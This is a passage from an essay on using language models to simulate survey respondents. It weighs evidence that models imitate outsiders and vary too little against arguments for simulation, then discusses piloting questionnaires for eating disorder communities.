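The researchers compared the four models' answers using six measures of similarity, giving 24 comparisons per group. On the question about life in America, the models' answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to members' answers in 18 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for White people. For example, when GPT-4 discussed immigration as a person with impaired vision, it focused on being unable to see the crowds at the border. Wang and colleagues connect this to a history of others speaking for disabled people, including studies that used blindfolded sighted people instead of blind people. The models did not show this problem when asked to judge whether a message was toxic.

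The models' answers also varied less than people's on nearly every measure. Raising GPT-4's temperature did not solve this. At 1.4 it wrote nonsense, and its answers still varied less in meaning than people's did.

According to Wang and colleagues, the models resemble outsiders because their training text rarely records who wrote it. Text that mentions blind people, for example, may well come from a sighted author. Training on members' own posts should reduce this problem, and Wang and colleagues make no claim about models trained on text linked to its authors' identities. But outsiders' writing may still shape a community-aligned model's answers on subjects the posts don't cover.

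Their explanation for the lack of variety, that training rewards the most likely text, is less convincing. Suppose that 60% of people answer yes to a question and 40% answer no. If p is the model's probability of answering yes, the usual training minimizes:

loss = −[0.6 × log p + 0.4 × log(1 − p)]

This is lowest when p is 0.6, not 1, so the training rewards a model for reproducing the split. Later training to make models helpful and inoffensive is a more likely cause of the lack of variety, and Wang and colleagues suspect it affected the two GPT models, whose answers varied least. Fine-tuning on posts could therefore restore some variety, but taking a majority vote over the answers would remove it.

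### The defense of simulation

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, accept that simulated answers vary too little and misrepresent some groups, but think these problems can be solved. They recommend replacing demographic labels with richer material, such as interviews or a participant's own messages and posts. They also suggest asking a model to predict people's answers as an expert would, instead of answering as if it were the person.

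Some of the best evidence that language models can predict how people respond comes from 70 survey experiments in the United States. GPT-4's predictions of the experiments' effects correlated with the real effects at 0.85, and the correlation was about as high for unpublished studies that the model could not have memorized. But correlations were low for field experiments and for differences in effects between demographic groups. Those weaknesses matter for eating disorder communities, because health services want to know what will work outside a survey and researchers want to know how communities differ.

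The two sides disagree less about ethics. Anthis and colleagues say they have not seen anyone propose replacing human participants entirely. Wang and colleagues accept that simulation may be reasonable in pilot studies, or when taking part could expose people to distressing material. Questions about eating disorders could meet the second condition, but that would not make a model's answers to them more accurate.

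### Piloting a questionnaire

Anthis and colleagues think simulations are already good enough for pilot studies, where errors usually do less harm. Most of that harm falls on the researcher, as long as real people answer the questionnaire before anyone relies on it. Cipriani and colleagues likewise recommend simulated answers for early drafts but not for validation at the level of individuals.

A community-aligned model could help in the same way. The keto model's most common answer, that it had never been on a diet, is poor evidence about people on a keto diet. But it might prompt a researcher to ask ten of them whether they count keto as a diet, and to reword the question if they don't. If the model's answer was misleading, the researcher has spent only the time needed for ten short conversations.

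Piloting is riskier when researchers use a model to choose which hypotheses to test. Hullman and colleagues explain that most candidate hypotheses in exploratory research are false, so even a small bias in the model can produce many false leads. In the 156 published experiments, models supported up to 81% of the main effects found in people and up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. If 10 of 100 hypotheses were true, a model with those rates would support about 8 true hypotheses and 75 false ones, so its choices would be no better than random. Those rates are upper limits, and large effects may be easier to predict. In another study, a model correctly predicted the direction of 10 of 12 effects, and both mistakes were on smaller effects.

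A bad pilot can also harm members of the community. If simulated respondents have no trouble with a question, the researcher may skip testing it on people, and members could then be the first to find it upsetting or confusing. For example, a few people who have had an eating disorder should read a questionnaire on the subject before it goes out, even if the simulated pilot went well.
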